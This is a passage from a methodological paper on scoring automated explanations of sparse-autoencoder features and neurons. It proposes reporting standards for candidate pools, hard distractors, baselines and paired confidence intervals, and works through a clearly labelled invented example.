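Newer graph benchmarks combine fixed candidates with harder ones. *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2023) mixes random wrong answers with links that existed in the past. *TGB 2.0* (Gastinger, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the target against every entity in three smaller datasets. For the larger ones, it uses wrong answers generated in advance, of the right type where possible. On a dataset small enough to rank in full, this gave scores closer to the full ranking than random sampling did. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) supplies 50 wrong answers of the right type per question, for methods too slow to rank everything. Shared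 tests like these let later researchers compare new methods with published results, as Pollard (2026) did in *EdgeReMIND* on all eight TGB 2.0 datasets.

Some recommender researchers now reject candidate sampling. Hidasi and Czapp argue for ranking every product and, if that takes too long, testing fewer users instead of fewer products. For dynamic graphs with a fixed list of possible answers, Yu and Ha recommend full ranking as the main evidence. This is partly a return to older practice, because the study that introduced their four datasets ranked every item before later researchers switched to samples. Anyone who also reports a sampled score should state the sampling rule, the pool size and which items could be drawn. Full ranking removes random variation from sampling and prevents researchers from picking convenient distractors, but it leaves unlabelled correct candidates in the pool,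 along with every duplicate of the target.

### Chen's four checks

The most specific reporting advice for explanation scores comes from Chen, who recommends four checks.

1. **Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.** Researchers choose a set of rules in advance, such as counting the marked tokens, and report the highest score any of them reaches. Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it exceeds that figure and a shuffled explanation doesn't.
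2. **Cut texts at random distances from the activation peak, and keep the marker that opens every input.** The random distance hides the peak's position. The marker matters because activations computed without it barely matched the stored ones, with a median correlation of 0.08 compared with 0.98 with it.
3. **Mark non-activating texts in the same way as activating ones.** The number and position of the marks then reveal nothing about the answer.
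4. **Report how much of a simulation score comes from within texts.** A judge can get a good score just by predicting which texts activate the feature, without knowing which words do.

For the last check, Chen splits the correlation r between true and predicted activations into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages, weighted by text length. The correlation ratios η and η̂ measure how much the true and predicted activations differ between texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On OpenAI's data, only 0.010 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from within texts. Most of the lead therefore gives little information about which words activate the neuron.

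These checks cover clues and what a simulation score measures, but not the size of the pool, the difficulty of the distractors or whether some distractors are correct.

### A proposed standard

The table adds those items. "Proposed here" marks a requirement that goes beyond published recommendations, even where some researchers already follow it.

| What to report | Why | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The collection, its size and how the targets were chosen | A pool can only be as varied as the collection it comes from. | Yu and Ha recommend stating which items can be drawn; targets proposed here |
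| The rule for drawing distractors, including exclusions | Pools of equal size can differ greatly in difficulty. | Recommended by Yu and Ha |
| Accuracy at 2, 10, 100 and about 1,000 candidates | Methods can change places as the pool grows. | Proposed here; Yu and Ha and Hidasi and Czapp recommend full ranking |
| At least one random and one hard pool | Random distractors test the broad subject, and hard ones test finer distinctions. | Proposed here |
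| A sampled audit for correct distractors | They limit the score that even a perfect explanation can reach. | Proposed here |
| The score with shuffled explanations | It shows how well the judge does without the right explanation. | Recommended by Chen |
| The best explanation-free rule | It reveals clues that this judge may have missed but another could use. | Recommended by Chen |
| The judge's version, settings and prompt, and the candidate order | Any of these can change which candidate the judge picks. | Proposed here; partly the practice of Nelson and colleagues and Luo and colleagues |
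| Identical pools for all compared methods | No method then benefits from easier distractors. | Practice of Gastinger and colleagues; requirement proposed here |
| The candidate lists and the target's rank in each trial | Others can test new methods and calculate scores for smaller random pools. | Lists: practice of *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*; ranks proposed here |
| Paired intervals that cover the targets and the draw of distractors | A difference may come from the particular features or distractors in the test. | Yu and Ha report paired intervals; covering both proposed here |

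Two practices make these items more useful. Luo and colleagues nested their random pools, so the larger pool contained all of the smaller one, and put the target in the same position for every model. Any change in score between pool sizes then comes from the added distractors, not from a new draw.

Researchers should also save the judge's answers. Nelson and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-4.1 and set its temperature to 0, which makes its output as repeatable as possible. When they had it regrade 1,000 items per dataset, 4 to 7 percent of the grades still changed on three of their benchmarks.

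### The standard filled in

Suppose researchers build a benchmark to compare two explainers, P and Q. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collection | 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder; 400 targets drawn at random |
| Random distractors | ten sets of 99 features, each set shared by all targets |
| Hard distractors | for each target, the nine features whose activations correlate most with its own, leaving out any above 0.9 as duplicates |
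| Audit | two people compared texts without seeing explanations; 0 of 200 random and 6 of 200 hard distractors were correct |
| Shuffled explanations | 1% with 99 random distractors, 12% with hard ones, for both explainers |
| Best explanation-free rule | "pick the feature that is active most often": 3% with 99 random distractors, 15% with hard ones |
| Judge | one dated version of a language model at temperature 0, with the full prompt published |
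| Order and ties | the judge rates each candidate in a separate prompt, so there is no order; ties broken at random |
| Pools | identical for P and Q |
| Release | candidate lists, explanations, ratings and ranks |

The researchers then publish these results, with 95 percent intervals for the difference:

| Pool | P | Q | P minus Q, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, random | 98% | 96% | +2 | +1 to +3 |
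| 10 candidates, random | 90% | 81% | +9 | +5 to +13 |
| 100 candidates, random | 72% | 66% | +6 | +1 to +11 |
| 991 candidates, random | 38% | 50% | −12 | −19 to −5 |
| 10 candidates, hard | 41% | 63% | −22 | −28 to −16 |

A reader would first check that the scores are well above both baselines. In the hard pools, P scores 41 percent and the best rule that uses no explanation scores 15 percent, so both explainers give the judge useful information.

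The reader would then look for the pool closest to the intended use. P is better for getting a rough idea of what a feature is about, and Q is better for telling similar features apart or finding one feature in a large dictionary. If a paper had reported scores only for a pool of ten random candidates, P would have looked better for every purpose.

The audit limits what the reader can conclude about the level of the scores. If 3 percent of hard distractors are correct, a perfect explanation would score about 88 percent, by the formula for unlabelled correct candidates. With only 200 distractors checked, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.4 percent, which puts this ceiling between 76 and 95 percent. For random distractors, finding no correct ones among 200 is not enough to show that the ceiling is at least 95 percent with 100 candidates. That would take a check of about 3,000 random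 distractors that found none correct.

Suppose another paper reports 93 percent for a third explainer, using ten random candidates from a different autoencoder. The reader can't conclude that this explainer beats P, which scored 90 percent, because the features, judge and texts differ. Running the third explainer on the released lists would show whether it beats P.

### Working out the interval

A paired comparison calculates the difference between the methods on each feature before averaging, which cancels out the difficulty that some features pose for every explainer. In the hard pools, the judge was right only with P's explanation on 36 of the 400 features and only with Q's on 124. Q therefore scores 88/400, or 22 points, higher, with a standard error of √(160 − 88²/400)/400, or about 3.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.8 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate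 sets of features would give a margin of 6.8 points.

In the random pools, all 400 targets share the same distractors, so one very general feature in a set can outscore many targets with vague descriptions. This would lower the scores of P and Q by different amounts. Resampling only the features would miss this effect, because every resample would contain the same distractors. The researchers should therefore draw both 400 features and ten distractor sets with replacement, recalculate the difference, repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

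A simple approximation shows how much each source contributes with 100 candidates, where P leads by 6 points:

| Source | Standard deviation of the difference | Number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, averaged over sets | 46 points | 400 | 46/√400 = 2.3 |
| Sets, averaged over features | 3.5 points | 10 | 3.5/√10 = 1.1 |
| Both | | | √(2.3² + 1.1²) = 2.6 |

The interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.55, or about 1 to 11 points. With a single set of distractors, it would have been about −2 to 14, but the researchers couldn't have calculated this, because they would have needed more than one set to estimate how much sets differ. The interval for 991 candidates has the same weakness, since the ten sets together make only one pool of that size.

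If each target has its own independently drawn distractors, resampling the features is enough, because the differences between features already include the random variation from drawing distractors. If the judge has scored every item in the collection separately, researchers can calculate the expected score over all possible random pools, as Yu and Ha do, so the draw adds no uncertainty.

Differences between training runs can add more uncertainty than the sampling of test events. When Yu and Ha added a component to a model for Reddit data, its score in the full ranking rose by 0.172. Resampling the test events gave an interval of 0.162 to 0.181 for this gain, while the variation between three training runs gave an interval of −0.014 to 0.357. Scores can also vary when an explainer writes different text on each run, so anyone making a claim about an explanation method should generate the explanations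 more than once.

The same caution applies when two benchmarks rank systems in opposite orders. Nelson and colleagues found that about three quarters of the disagreements between rankings from language-model labels and human labels involved systems that couldn't be reliably told apart using the human labels either.

### What the standard costs

Scoring against a large pool takes little compute when the judge is an encoding model. On one graphics card, Yu and Ha needed about 0.14 milliseconds per test event for 20 candidates and about 5 milliseconds for 800 to 1,000.

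A language model that rates each candidate separately is much more expensive. If 1,000 ratings cost $1, the invented benchmark would cost about $400 per explainer with 400 targets and 1,000 ratings each. Ranking every target against the whole dictionary would cost about $6,600. Testing fewer targets, as Hidasi and Czapp advise, would keep the cost of full ranking at $400 but leave only 24 targets, with a margin of error of about 20 points on a score of 50 percent. Full ranking is therefore a sensible default when the judge is cheap, but a large sample of candidates is a better compromise when the judge is expensive.

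The audit costs less because researchers can label the distractors that duplicate the target once and reuse those labels for every explainer, whereas each new explanation needs new ratings. Beňová and colleagues paid about $6 for o3 to label 6,554 image-caption pairs, but o3 missed many correct matches, so people would still have to check some of the labels. Shuffled explanations need only a small extra run, which costs about $44 per explainer in the example if researchers use the hard pools and one set of random distractors.

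Developers can also tune their prompts to a fixed public pool. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on the 400 hard pools and publishes the best result. If the errors were independent, luck alone would raise a score of about 60 percent by nearly 5 points. The real gain would be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same features. Organisers can guard against this by keeping a second set of targets and pools private, drawing it by the published rule and reporting scores on both sets. Outsiders can't check a private pool for clues or for distractors that are also correct answers, so the organisers should release it when they replace it.

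A small pool is sometimes enough, such as when a developer wants to know whether a new explainer works at all. Testing 100 features with ten candidates each would cost about $1 at the price assumed above. If the new explainer scored 80 percent and the old one 50 percent, the interval for the difference would be roughly 17 to 43 points, which is precise enough to decide which one to develop further. The pool should include a few hard distractors, because even a lead this large against random distractors can reverse when the real task involves thousands of candidates.
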